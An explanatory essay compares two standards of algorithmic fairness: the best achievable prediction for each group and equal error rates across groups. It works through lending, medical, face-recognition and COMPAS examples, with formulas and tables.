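# Fairness as the best achievable prediction for every group, compared with equal error across groups

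## Groups, losses and the two standards of fairness

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated predictions treat different groups of people. Lenders use software to predict who will repay a loan, hospitals to predict which patients will fall seriously ill, and police forces to identify faces in photographs. Such software is rarely equally good for everybody, and researchers have proposed several standards for when that is unfair. Equal-error criteria require some rate of mistakes to be the same in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave two of these criteria their usual form. Per-group optimality requires that no group get predictions much worse than the best available rule could give that group, whether or not error rates are equal across groups. A predictor can meet either standard while failing the other. Blum and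 Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, proposed per-group optimality for predictions about people who arrive one at a time, and Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, proposed it for predictors learned from a fixed set of past cases.

### Predictors, losses and group risk

A predictor, f, is a function that takes recorded facts about a person, called features (x), and returns a guess about something not yet known, called the label (y). Features might include income, age, test results or a photograph. For a lender, y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if the applicant would default, and f(x) is the lender's guess at y.

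A loss is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad a single guess is. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. If the predictor gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, a common choice is the squared loss. For example, a forecast of 0.7 for someone who repays has a squared loss of (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. The average loss over everyone is the predictor's risk, and under the 0-1 loss the risk is the error rate.

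A group is any subset of these people that their features pick out, such as women, people under thirty, or patients of one clinic. The group risk L(f | g) is the average loss of f over the members of group g alone:

L(f | g) = average of loss(f(x), y) over people with x in g.

When every person belongs to exactly one group, the overall risk is the average of the group risks, weighted by each group's share of the population, so a small group has little influence on it. If 2% of patients belong to some group and a model is wrong about half of them, they add one percentage point to the overall error, and a developer who looks only at the total may never notice. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2022) gives a medical example. Some aggressive cancers are rarer than some slow-growing ones, so a classifier whose mistakes cluster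 on the rare, aggressive cancers can have higher overall accuracy than one whose mistakes are spread evenly. The more accurate classifier is then worse for the patients who most need treatment. The data may not even record the relevant subtype, a problem called hidden stratification.

Average accuracy can also hide differences between demographic groups. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Two existing face datasets they examined were 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned, so average accuracy on either would have shown little of this gap. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported that face recognition tests by the US National Institute of Standards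 and Technology still show differences between demographic groups.

### Two kinds of mistake, and the equal-error standard

An error rate lumps together mistakes that have very different consequences. A false positive is a guess of 1 where the truth is 0: the lender expects repayment and the borrower defaults. A false negative is a guess of 0 where the truth is 1, and here the lender turns away somebody who would have repaid. The false positive rate of a group is the share of its true 0s that the predictor gets wrong, and the false negative rate is the share of its true 1s that the predictor gets wrong. As Blum and Lykouris note, the ordinary error rate combines the two according to how common each label is in the group:

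error rate = (false positive rate × share of 0s) + (false negative rate × share of 1s).

In its simplest form the equal-error standard is a statement about group risks:

L(f | g) = L(f | g′) for every pair of groups g and g′.

Other versions replace L with different rates. Hardt and colleagues define equalised odds as having equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates across groups, where the true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate. Their weaker criterion, equal opportunity, covers only people whose true label is the favourable one. In lending, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they belong to.

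The same predictor can satisfy one of these versions and violate another. Suppose a lender has 800 applicants from group A, of whom 600 would repay, and 200 from group B, of whom 100 would repay. In A the lender refuses 60 people who would have repaid and accepts 100 who default. In B it refuses 30 who would have repaid and accepts 10 who default. The error rate is 20% in both groups, with 160 mistakes out of 800 in A and 40 out of 200 in B. But the lender refuses 30% of the applicants who would have repaid in B and 10% of those in A, which violates equal opportunity.

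Changing the setting of a system can also move the inequality from one sort of mistake to another. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) is a test of the program that British police used to search custody photographs; according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test, forces ran around 25,000 searches a month. When the person in the submitted image was in the test database and the program had no minimum score for a match, it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. The laboratory also ran searches for people who were not in the database, and counted how often the program returned a candidate scoring above a threshold of 0.8. The results for these false positives were:

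- 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects;
- within the last of those groups, 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false positives, so the false positive rate was equal across groups. But the program found the right person less often than at the lower threshold, and the rate differed by group, at 98% for Asian subjects, 91% for White subjects and 87% for Black subjects. Asian subjects, who had the best identification rate at 0.9, had a far higher false positive rate than White subjects at the lower threshold. By December 2025 the Home Office had procured a replacement that it says police can use at settings with no significant demographic variation.

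Under the 0-1 loss, each mistake about a member of B adds 1/200 to the group's error rate, whoever that member is. A loss is decomposable if the group's loss is the average of its members' losses, as it is here. The false positive rate is not decomposable, since the weight of one person's case depends on the labels of everyone else in the group. One wrongful acceptance in B adds 1/100 to the false positive rate because 100 people in B would default. If only 20 would default, it would add 1/20.

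### The best achievable prediction for each group

Per-group optimality needs something that the equal-error standard does without: a list of alternatives. The benchmark class, H, is the set of prediction rules against which the predictor has to hold up. It might be every decision tree of a certain size, or a handful of rules that the lender, outside companies and the groups themselves have put forward, which is how Blum and Lykouris set it up. The excess risk of f on a group is its group risk minus the group risk of whichever rule in H is best for that group. The standard is that excess risk be small everywhere:

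L(f | g) ≤ (minimum over h in H of L(h | g)) + ε, for every group g.

The tolerance ε is needed because a finite sample is not enough to identify the best rule exactly. Tosh and Hsu let ε vary with the group, so that a group with fewer examples gets a looser guarantee.

This standard differs from the usual goal of machine learning because it takes the minimum over H separately for each group, so the rule used for comparison can differ between groups. The usual goal is a predictor whose risk over the whole population is close to that of the single best rule in H. Rothblum and Yona illustrate the difference with a large group T and a small group S. For each group, a straight line through the feature space separates the 1s from the 0s almost perfectly, but T's line is bad for S and S's line is bad for T. If S is small enough, using T's line for everyone meets the usual goal. It fails the per-group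 standard because H contains a much better rule for S.

Blum and Lykouris define a predictor as unfair to a group, relative to H, if some rule in H does significantly better on that group. The better rule is a witness to the unfairness. Showing that a predictor is unfair therefore requires such a rule, and neither a high error rate nor a gap between groups is enough by itself.

### One example with three predictors

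Take the same 1,000 people, 800 in group A and 200 in group B, and let H contain two rules. Rule 1 is wrong about 10% of A and 35% of B. Rule 2 is wrong about 20% of each. Suppose also that no other predictor within reach does better than 10% on A or 20% on B. A lender could do any of the following:

- use rule 1 for everyone, since it is the single rule with the lowest overall error;
- use rule 2 for everyone, which makes the error rates equal;
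- use rule 1 for members of A and rule 2 for members of B.

| Predictor | Error on A | Error on B | Overall error | Gap between groups | Excess risk on A | Excess risk on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single rule | 10% | 35% | 15% | 25 points | 0 | 15 points |
| Equal-error predictor | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 10 points | 0 |
| Per-group predictor | 10% | 20% | 12% | 10 points | 0 | 0 |

The best single rule makes mistakes on 150 people, the equal-error predictor on 200 and the per-group predictor on 120. In group B, the best single rule makes mistakes on 70 people and each of the other two on 40.

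The gap column shows whether a predictor meets the equal-error standard, and the last two columns show whether it meets per-group optimality. The best single rule fails the first because B's error is three and a half times A's, and the second because rule 2 would have cut B's error from 35% to 20%. The other two predictors each meet only one standard. The equal-error predictor fails per-group optimality because rule 1 would make 80 fewer mistakes on A. The per-group predictor is optimal for each group because no rule has lower error on either one, but it leaves a gap of 10 points.

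Given these rules, no predictor has zeros in all three of those columns, because zero excess risk requires an error of 10% in A and 20% in B. The two standards can be met together only if the best achievable error is the same in both groups or the tolerance is wide enough to cover the difference. The lender could also equalize error without rule 2. Starting from the per-group predictor, it could reach 20% in both groups by reversing the decision for one randomly chosen member of A in every eight. The arguments for each standard concern whether equality is worth having if it means making predictions for A worse, and whether a 10-point gap is tolerable when no known rule would narrow it without raising A's error.

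The per-group predictor is also more accurate overall than either rule in H, and it is not in H. This is typical because, when groups have different best rules, there may be no single rule in H that does well on all of them, and the learner has to combine rules from H into a new predictor.

### Disjoint groups and overlapping groups

That predictor was easy to build because A and B are disjoint, meaning that nobody belongs to both. For any disjoint groups, we can find the rule that does best on each group's past cases and apply it to new members of that group. The choice of rule for one group doesn't affect predictions for the others. We may still have too little data from a small group to identify its best rule, but this is a common problem when learning from few examples.

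Most groups that people care about overlap. A Black woman aged 21 to 29 in the British face recognition test belonged to three groups, by sex, race and age, and the 9.9% figure appeared only where two of them overlapped. Suppose the lending example also has a group C, everyone over sixty-five, with some members from A and some from B, and that H also contains a third rule that is best for C. For a seventy-year-old in A, rule 1, the best for A, may predict default while rule 3, the best for C, predicts repayment. The instruction to use each group's best rule then can't be followed, because it gives two answers for one person.

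An obvious solution is to divide the population into cells, where two people share a cell if they belong to exactly the same groups. Members of A over sixty-five form one cell and younger members of A another. The cells are disjoint, so we can again pick the best rule for each one. If the loss is decomposable, the resulting predictor does at least as well as every rule in H on each original group, because each group is made up of whole cells and its loss is the weighted average of theirs.

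Ten yes-or-no attributes can produce 1,024 cells, more than the 1,000 applicants in the example, so many cells would have no data and others would have data on only one or two people. In *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, Okoroafor (2026) considers a hospital that wants good predictions for every group of patients that a small decision tree could describe, and these groups are too numerous to list.

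Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, work out how much worse predictions can get when a learner treats each cell separately. They divide a population into m equally large cells and define m groups, each containing everybody outside one particular cell, so the groups overlap almost completely. H has only two rules, "always guess 1" and "always guess 0". Either 1 is slightly more common than 0 in every cell, or it is slightly less common in every cell, and the learner does not know which. The same rule is therefore best for all the groups, and pooling the data is the sensible way to find it. A learner who treats each cell separately has only about n/m of the n examples for each decision, too few to detect the slight difference, and picks the wrong rule in many cells.

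In this construction, the cell-by-cell learner's excess risk on a group g can be as large as a constant times √(m / (n·P(g))), where P(g) is the group's share of the population. Methods that reuse data across overlapping groups replace m under the root with a term that grows only with log m. Ignoring constants, 100 groups contribute a factor of 10 for the cell-by-cell learner and about 2 for the methods that reuse data.

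The cell argument also depends on the loss being a plain average. Blum and Lykouris show that if each group's loss is instead the average of its false positive and false negative rates, two overlapping groups can each have a good rule of their own while no single predictor does nearly as well for both, however much data its designer has.

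## The case for equal error rates

In the lending example, the per-group predictor is wrong for 20% of group B and 10% of group A, and no available rule would do better for B. Supporters of equal error rates think B's members still have a complaint. Nobody in B chose to be hard to predict, yet the lender may turn away a larger share of B's good borrowers than of A's. The lender also has some control over which rules are available, because it can pay for better data, but it has little reason to do so when B brings in a small share of the profit. Hardt and colleagues say their approach moves the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision maker.

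### Equalising errors without retraining the model

Hardt and colleagues write equalised odds, the equality of false positive and true positive rates, as a kind of independence. Among people with the same true label, the prediction must have nothing to do with group membership:

Pr(f(x) = 1 | y, group A) = Pr(f(x) = 1 | y, group B), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

Equal opportunity keeps only the equation for y = 1. A perfect predictor always satisfies both criteria, which is one reason Hardt and colleagues prefer them to demographic parity, which requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. Demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor if repayment rates differ between groups. A lender can also satisfy it by approving good borrowers in one group and bad borrowers in the other, as long as the approval rates match.

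Lenders usually compute a score and approve everyone above a threshold. The method of Hardt and colleagues leaves the score alone and changes only the decisions that follow from it, which is why they call it post-processing. It needs nothing but the score, the group and the true outcome for a set of past cases, and it has five steps:

1. For each group, work out the false positive rate and the true positive rate at every possible threshold, and plot each pair as a point. A very high threshold approves nobody and gives the point (0, 0), and a very low one approves everybody and gives (1, 1). The points in between form the group's ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic). The higher the curve, the better the score separates repayers from defaulters in that group.
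2. Add the pairs that the lender can reach by randomising. If it chooses by lot between two thresholds for each member of a group, the group's rates fall on the straight line between the two matching points on its curve. These lines fill in the area under the curve.
3. Find the pairs that lie in every group's area. Only these can be the same for all groups.
4. From the shared pairs, choose the one with the lowest expected loss, given the cost of each kind of mistake.
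5. For each group, find the threshold, or the two thresholds and the odds of using each, that gives the chosen pair.

Suppose the best shared pair is a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 70%, and that this point is on B's curve, so B needs only one threshold. The score is more accurate in A, where a single threshold could approve 90% of repayers and the same 20% of defaulters. To give A the same rates as B, the lender uses two thresholds. In A, 5% of defaulters and 60% of repayers score above the upper one, and 65% of defaulters and all repayers score above the lower one. The lender approves everyone above the upper threshold, nobody below the lower one, and a random quarter of the people in between. Approving that quarter raises the false positive rate from 5% to 20% and the true positive rate from 60% to 70%.

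Under equal opportunity the lender only has to match the true positive rate. It can then use one threshold for each group, keeping each on its own curve without randomising. The lender could approve 70% of repayers in both groups and still use the more accurate score in A to approve fewer defaulters there.

Hardt and colleagues prove that if a finished score is the best possible estimate of the probability that y = 1, given a person's features and group, then some adjustment of it has the lowest loss of any predictor with equalised odds. For an imperfect score, they prove that the extra loss is at most 2√2 times the largest gap between the distributions of the actual score and the ideal one, within any combination of group and label.

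### Who pays for poor predictions

At each false positive rate, the highest true positive rate that all groups can share is the one on the lowest ROC curve. The lender therefore can't make full use of an accurate score in one group until it has a comparably accurate score in the others. This gives it a reason to collect data on the group with the lowest curve and to look for features that predict well for that group. Per-group optimality compares a lender only with rules already in H, so it doesn't obviously create the same incentive.

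Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of their criteria using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the group. They counted a person as a defaulter if he or she left some debt unpaid for at least 90 days within the following 18 to 24 months. Their imagined lender breaks even on a group of borrowers when 82% of them do not default. They compared the lender's profit under several rules with the most it could earn by setting a separate threshold for each race with no fairness constraint:

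| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The scores were most accurate for white people, the majority. With one threshold for everybody, or with the profit-maximising thresholds, Black people who would have repaid were much less likely to get a loan than others who would have repaid. Neither rule gives the lender much reason to change this, because a small group may not be worth the effort of predicting well. Under equal opportunity, the lender must approve the same share of good borrowers in every group. It therefore makes more bad loans in the badly predicted group, and can reduce those losses by predicting better. Equalised odds gives a stronger incentive, because the lender must also make worse decisions about everybody else, however small the badly predicted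 group is.

The argument assumes that the lender bears the cost, which is only partly true. In the example with two thresholds, the lender refuses 30% of A's good borrowers when it could have refused 10%, so the policy also denies loans to good borrowers who would otherwise have got them. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that equalised odds made it slightly harder for non-defaulters of every race to get loans. Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) go further in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, arguing that formal criteria of fairness can harm the groups they are supposed to protect.

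The incentive also works only if the lender can still improve its predictions. Hardt and colleagues advise post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option, but in that case the lender has nothing to invest in. The argument is therefore better suited to a lasting requirement, such as one a regulator might impose, than to a single adjustment of a finished model.

### The moral argument

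The moral argument became prominent through a dispute about COMPAS, a program that many American states use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and more often mislabelled white defendants as low-risk. Its overall error rate was roughly the same for both groups. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants.

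Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, explains the dispute with an invented medical test, which she applies to 100 people from each of two groups, the Greens and the Blues:

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, tests positive | 60 | 16 |
| Healthy, tests positive | 20 | 5 |
| Sick, tests negative | 6 | 22 |
| Healthy, tests negative | 14 | 57 |
| Overall error rate | 26% | 27% |
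| Positive results that are correct | 75% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 59% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 9% | 58% |

A positive result is about equally reliable in both groups. But a healthy Green has a 59% chance of a false alarm, compared with 8% for a healthy Blue, and the test misses sick Blues about six times as often as sick Greens. The difference comes from how common the disease is: 66 Greens are sick and only 38 Blues. If p is the share of a group that is sick, and PPV is the share of its positive results that are correct, then

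false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate).

If both groups had the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the Greens' false positive rate would still be about 3.2 times the Blues', because p/(1 − p) is 1.94 for the Greens and 0.61 for the Blues.

A similar conflict arises for scores. A score is calibrated within groups if, in every group, people with a given score have the predicted trait at the rate the score states. Calibration and equalised odds can't both hold except in trivial cases. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that a strictly weaker criterion than calibration also conflicts with equalised odds. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) identifies another weakening of calibration, called Spanning, that does not conflict with equalised odds.

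Supporters of equal error rates need a reason to give up calibration instead. Hellman argues that calibration concerns what we should believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns what we do to people, and what we do depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Lippert-Rasmussen adds in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that we don't regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

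Hellman argues that a decision maker must strike the same balance between false positives and false negatives for each group, though she doesn't argue that the error rates themselves must be equal. It would plainly be discrimination if juries could convict Black defendants on the balance of probabilities but needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants. Under that policy, juries would accept more wrongful convictions per wrongful acquittal when the defendant is Black. Hellman thinks the COMPAS figures caused such anger because the program appeared to "treat blacks like terrorists and whites like Englishmen".

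But Hellman adds that the balance of mistakes depends on who goes through the system as well as on the standard of proof. If police arrested the first 100 people they met, a fair court would free far more people per conviction than if police arrested only people they had strong evidence against. Error rates can therefore differ between groups even when people with similar evidence against them are treated alike. She regards unequal rates as a warning sign, a reason to check whether the data are biased (arrest records, for example, depend on where police patrol) and whether the program turns a past injustice into a new disadvantage.

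Hardt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by another route. They describe two situations:

- In one, the most accurate score uses a person's group directly, as a kind of profiling.
- In the other, it uses only wealth, which determines the chance of repayment and happens to differ between groups.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" constructs two situations in which score, group and outcome have identical joint statistics. The score fails equalised odds in both, and no test that uses only those statistics can tell the situations apart. The paper recommends its criteria as a way to find problems that need investigation, not as proof that a system is fair or unfair.

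An objection to requiring equal error rates remains even when the data are perfect. Suppose half of group A's applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and the other half a 10% chance, while in group B the chances are 60% and 40%. Half of each group repays. A lender who knows these chances exactly and approves everyone above 50% will refuse 10% of A's repayers and 40% of B's, and approve 10% of A's defaulters and 40% of B's. These large gaps arise even though the lender used the same threshold for everybody and made no avoidable mistake. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, makes an objection of this kind using cases in which the predictions match everyone's true chances.

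Philosophers who regard equalised odds as a requirement of fair procedure reply that the answer depends on what makes somebody qualified. If an applicant qualifies by having a better than even chance of repaying, the lender has classified everyone correctly and there are no errors to equalise. In other cases the qualification is already a settled fact, such as whether a defendant committed the crime. The true chances are then all 0% or 100%, and any difference in errors between groups comes from a difference in the evidence. The evidence also tends to be worse for marginalised people, because poverty and lack of opportunity make people who are not risky look risky. But a designer can't be sure of meeting the requirement, since it depends on facts that the designer can't fully observe, and the reply supports equal error rates only after we have settled what counts as an error.

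Hellman puts the claim behind per-group optimality, that a group is entitled to the best available predictions, in a different category because it compares how people are treated with how they could have been treated, not one group with another. She doubts that anyone has a legal or moral right to the best available decision-making tool. But she considers better accuracy the most promising way to reduce the unfairness, and suggests letting programs take race into account when choosing which other features to rely on. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people. In practice this is close to finding the best rule for each group. Hellman thinks American constitutional law may permit it, but not different score thresholds for different races, which post-processing normally requires.

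### Equal errors for overlapping groups

If a lender equalises errors between men and women, and separately between Black and white applicants, Black women may still get much worse predictions. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the population is split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier accepts all Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of all men, half of all women, half of all Black people and half of all white people, but no Black women or white men. If the true labels are coin flips, it also satisfies equal opportunity by race and by gender.

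Such violations can arise without anyone intending them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* reports similar violations after standard methods were applied to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common fairness methods in later experiments often met their constraints for the listed groups but substantially violated them for intersections of those groups.

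No one can equalise errors over every possible subgroup, because any imperfect predictor is maximally inaccurate on the group of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore choose a collection of groups, G, that simple functions of the protected attributes can describe. For false positives, they require that

α(g) × |FPR(f) − FPR(f | g)| ≤ γ, for every group g in G.

Here FPR is the false positive rate, γ is a tolerance, and α(g) is the share of the population that belongs to g and has true label 0. In the example with coin-flip labels, α is 1/8 for Black women. Their false positive rate is 0%, compared with 50% overall, so the left-hand side is 1/16. The left-hand side is 0 for women as a whole and for Black people as a whole.

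The weight α(g) keeps the data requirement manageable by discounting violations in tiny groups, whose error rates nobody can estimate precisely. Finding violations efficiently is harder. If a group receives a yes decision more often than average, knowing who belongs to it helps to predict the classifier's decisions. Conversely, a simple rule that predicts those decisions from the protected attributes better than chance identifies a group that the classifier treats differently. Kearns and colleagues use this connection to prove that looking for violations is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a well-known problem of finding a rule that does somewhat better than chance, even when no rule is perfect. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can solve this problem in every case, even for groups defined by simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. But ordinary learning methods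 often do well on such problems in practice.

Kearns and colleagues train a fair classifier through a game between two algorithms. The Auditor looks for the group with the largest violation and attaches a penalty to it. The Learner then finds the classifier with the lowest total of errors and penalties. They repeat this many times, and the result is a random mixture of the Learner's classifiers. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer has equal error rates in every group, so a solution always exists, however many groups overlap. The difficulty is finding one that is also accurate.

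They tried a version of this on data from 1,994 American communities, predicting which ones were in the top 30% for violent crime. G contained every group that a weighted sum of 18 attributes, mostly about race, could pick out. Always guessing "low crime" gives an error of about 0.30. The method's error ranged from about 0.21 with no violation that the Auditor could find to about 0.12 with a violation of 0.025. These figures come from the training data, and the Auditor used simple regressions that can miss violations. Still, requiring equality increased error substantially here, though the resulting classifier was more accurate than always guessing "low crime".

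Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, object to the weight α(g), which loosens the standard for small groups. Per-group optimality also gives small groups looser guarantees, but the effect of the weight can be extreme. In their version, which multiplies the gap in accuracy by the group's share of the data, a tolerance of 0.01 places no limit on predictions for a group that makes up less than 1% of the data. The weight can also give designers a reason not to collect more data on a small group. Suppose a predictor is right about 85% of people overall but only 15% of a group that makes up 1% of the data. The weighted gap is 0.007, so the predictor passes. If the designer collects more data until the group makes up 20%, and the two accuracies stay the same, the weighted gap is 0.14 and the predictor fails.

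Dropping the weight brings back the problem of tiny samples. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 intersections from a modest list of attributes that might matter in a European audit. They propose testing whether each group's accuracy is above a fixed level, and presuming that it is not until the data show otherwise. If a predictor is right about 80% of a sample of 100 people from a group, the designer can claim an accuracy of only about 73% after allowing for sampling error. With 1,000 people the figure is about 78%, so collecting more data helps the designer pass. The test requires good enough predictions for every group, but allows some groups to get better ones than others.

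## The case for the best achievable prediction in each group

Like the accuracy test of Himmelreich and colleagues, per-group optimality allows some groups to get better predictions than others. Blum and Lykouris defend it by appealing to what people want from a prediction.

### When people want an accurate prediction

In some settings, people want a program's judgment of them to be right. A student who enters an honours class unprepared may damage her academic record. A microloan can seriously harm a borrower who can't repay it. A drug may have bad effects without improving the patient's health. Wrongly accepting or rejecting these people hurts them, and they gain nothing if the program also makes more mistakes about somebody else.

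A hospital's model may predict badly for a minority because the hospital has too little data on them. The hospital can't fix this until it has more data, but it could equalise the error rates at once by deliberately giving the majority worse treatment. This wouldn't improve care for any patient in the minority, and Blum and Lykouris regard it as clearly inappropriate.

Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, give a similar example about a school, and work out when a concern for equality starts to do this kind of harm. A teacher is planning a semester and wants a weaker group of students to catch up with a stronger one. Suppose the teacher chooses the curriculum that minimises

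(1 − λ) × (L(A) + L(B)) + λ × |L(A) − L(B)|,

where L(A) and L(B) are the losses of the two groups and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on equality. If A is the stronger group, this equals L(B) + (1 − 2λ) × L(A). When λ is above 1/2, the weight on A's loss is negative, so the teacher can improve the total by teaching A badly.

The same thing happens in the lending example. With λ at 1/4, the per-group predictor scores better than the equal-error predictor, 0.25 to 0.30. With λ at 3/4, the equal-error predictor scores better, 0.10 to 0.15, although it makes 80 more mistakes about A and no fewer about B. Dwork and colleagues accept that someone might still choose the equal-error predictor in a setting where a lottery would be better than any inequity.

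Hardt and colleagues' incentive argument is a possible reply, but it doesn't help a hospital that can't get more data. The harm can also grow with the number of groups. Rothblum and Yona note that equality across a rich collection of groups may require trivial predictions, or deliberately worse ones for some groups.

### Complaints that come with a better rule

Under Blum and Lykouris's standard, a group's complaint must be backed by an available rule that does significantly better on its members. The group or an outside organisation can propose such a rule even after the predictor is in use, and from then on the predictor has to do nearly as well on that group as the new rule.

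Dwork and colleagues had already described a similar complaint. If a lender uses one linear rule for everybody, members of a group might ask, "why don't you use this other classifier on our group". In their version, the other classifier is more accurate for the group and approves the same number of its members, so the change doesn't affect the group's position relative to others. Blum and Lykouris don't require the number of approvals to stay the same.

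In the lending example, the equal-error predictor is unfair to A, with rule 1 as the witness, and the best single rule is unfair to B, with rule 2 as the witness. Neither group has a witness against the per-group predictor, so by this standard the remaining gap of 10 points is not unfair to anyone. B's members may still want the lender to collect better data, but they can't yet show that the predictor is unfair.

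That conclusion can change even if the predictions stay the same. If a researcher finds a rule that is wrong about only 12% of B, the lender's 20% error rate becomes unfair to B. The standard depends on which rules are available for comparison, so a decision maker could weaken it by leaving good rules out.

Blum and Lykouris also describe their standard in terms of individual rationality, a game theory condition under which no participant would do better by leaving. They treat each group as a player that aims to minimize its members' total loss. A representative can take the group out of the shared system and run a separate predictor, such as a members-only lending agency, using the rules the group knows. A would avoid 80 mistakes by leaving the equal-error predictor, and B would avoid 30 by leaving the best single rule. Neither would gain by leaving the per-group predictor.

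A real system needs time to learn which rules work, so early on a group could gain a little by leaving. Blum and Lykouris therefore require only that the average gain per member shrink towards zero as the system sees more of the group. Few groups could really leave, since patients may have only one hospital and a small group may not have the money to run a lender. But at a minimum, a shared system should still serve each group about as well as the group could serve itself with the same rules.

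### When people want a favourable outcome

Blum and Lykouris limit their argument to settings where the people concerned and the designer both want accurate predictions. They give recidivism scoring as an exception, because a defendant wants to go free whether or not a prediction of reoffending would be correct. If defendants could leave and run their own predictor, they might choose one that rated everybody low-risk, so a more accurate rule would give them no reason to stay. In such settings, Blum and Lykouris think balance criteria help find inequities, which often have to be remedied through policy rather than the algorithm.

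Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, make a similar distinction for a different reason. They consider equality across groups suitable for hiring and sentencing, where unequal treatment may amount to wrongful discrimination. In medicine, they interpret the principles of doing the best one can for patients and doing no harm as calling for the most accurate model for each group, provided that no group is worse off as a result.

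Lending is harder to classify. Blum and Lykouris cite Liu, Dean and colleagues (*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, 2018) for the claim that a loan can harm the borrower. Liu and colleagues, who include Hardt, model the lender's profit or loss alongside the borrower's credit score, which rises after repayment and falls after a default. They assume that the lender takes the greater risk, since it earns only interest if the borrower repays but can lose the whole loan if the borrower defaults.

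Suppose a lender gains 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default. It breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying. If repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default takes away 150, the borrower breaks even at about 67%. Above 80%, both gain on average from the loan, and below 67%, both lose. Between 67% and 80%, the borrower would gain on average, but the lender has reason to refuse the loan.

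The 0-1 loss matches neither side's interests here. It counts both kinds of mistake equally, so the best rule approves everyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, including people whom the loan will harm on average. If a false positive counts twice as much as a false negative, the cut-off moves to 67%, which is the borrower's break-even point. This weighted loss is still decomposable, because the penalty for each person's mistake is fixed. Per-group optimality would serve borrowers better under this loss than under the 0-1 loss.

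The choice of loss can also reverse a group's preference between two rules. Suppose that rule 1 and rule 2 treat the 200 members of B as follows, with the same gain of 75 points for each repayment:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 95 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Defaulters approved | 65 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Loans | 160 | 80 |
| Error rate | 35% | 20% |
| Total change in B's scores, if a default costs 150 points | −2,625 | +3,750 |
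| Total change in B's scores, if a default costs 25 points | +5,500 | +5,000 |

If a default lowers a borrower's credit score by more than about 34 points, B is better off with rule 2, the more accurate rule, as Blum and Lykouris's argument assumes. Below that threshold, B is better off with rule 1, even though it is wrong much more often. Rule 2 is then evidence against rule 1 if we count mistakes, but not if we measure the effect on B's credit scores.

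Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, measure a group's interests by favourable decisions alone. They propose two conditions:

- Preferred treatment: each group gets at least as large a share of favourable decisions from its own classifier as it would from any other group's.
- Preferred impact: each group gets at least as large a share as it would under a classifier that gives every group the same share.

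A lender that uses rule 1 for A and rule 2 for B does not satisfy preferred treatment, because rule 1 would give B twice as many loans. The same predictor is perfectly fair by Blum and Lykouris's standard.

Judging fairness by counting favourable decisions also has problems. Krishnaswamy, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Fair for All*, point out that if every applicant wants a loan and nobody may envy anybody else, the lender has to give everyone the same decision. More loans can also leave a group worse off. Liu and colleagues prove that requiring either equal approval rates or equal opportunity can make a lender approve so many likely defaulters that the disadvantaged group's average score falls, especially when the group is a small part of the population. Under their assumption about risk, a lender that only maximises profit never causes such a fall, though it may lend less than would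 be best for the group. If the lender underestimates the group's ability to repay, the equality criteria are more likely to help.

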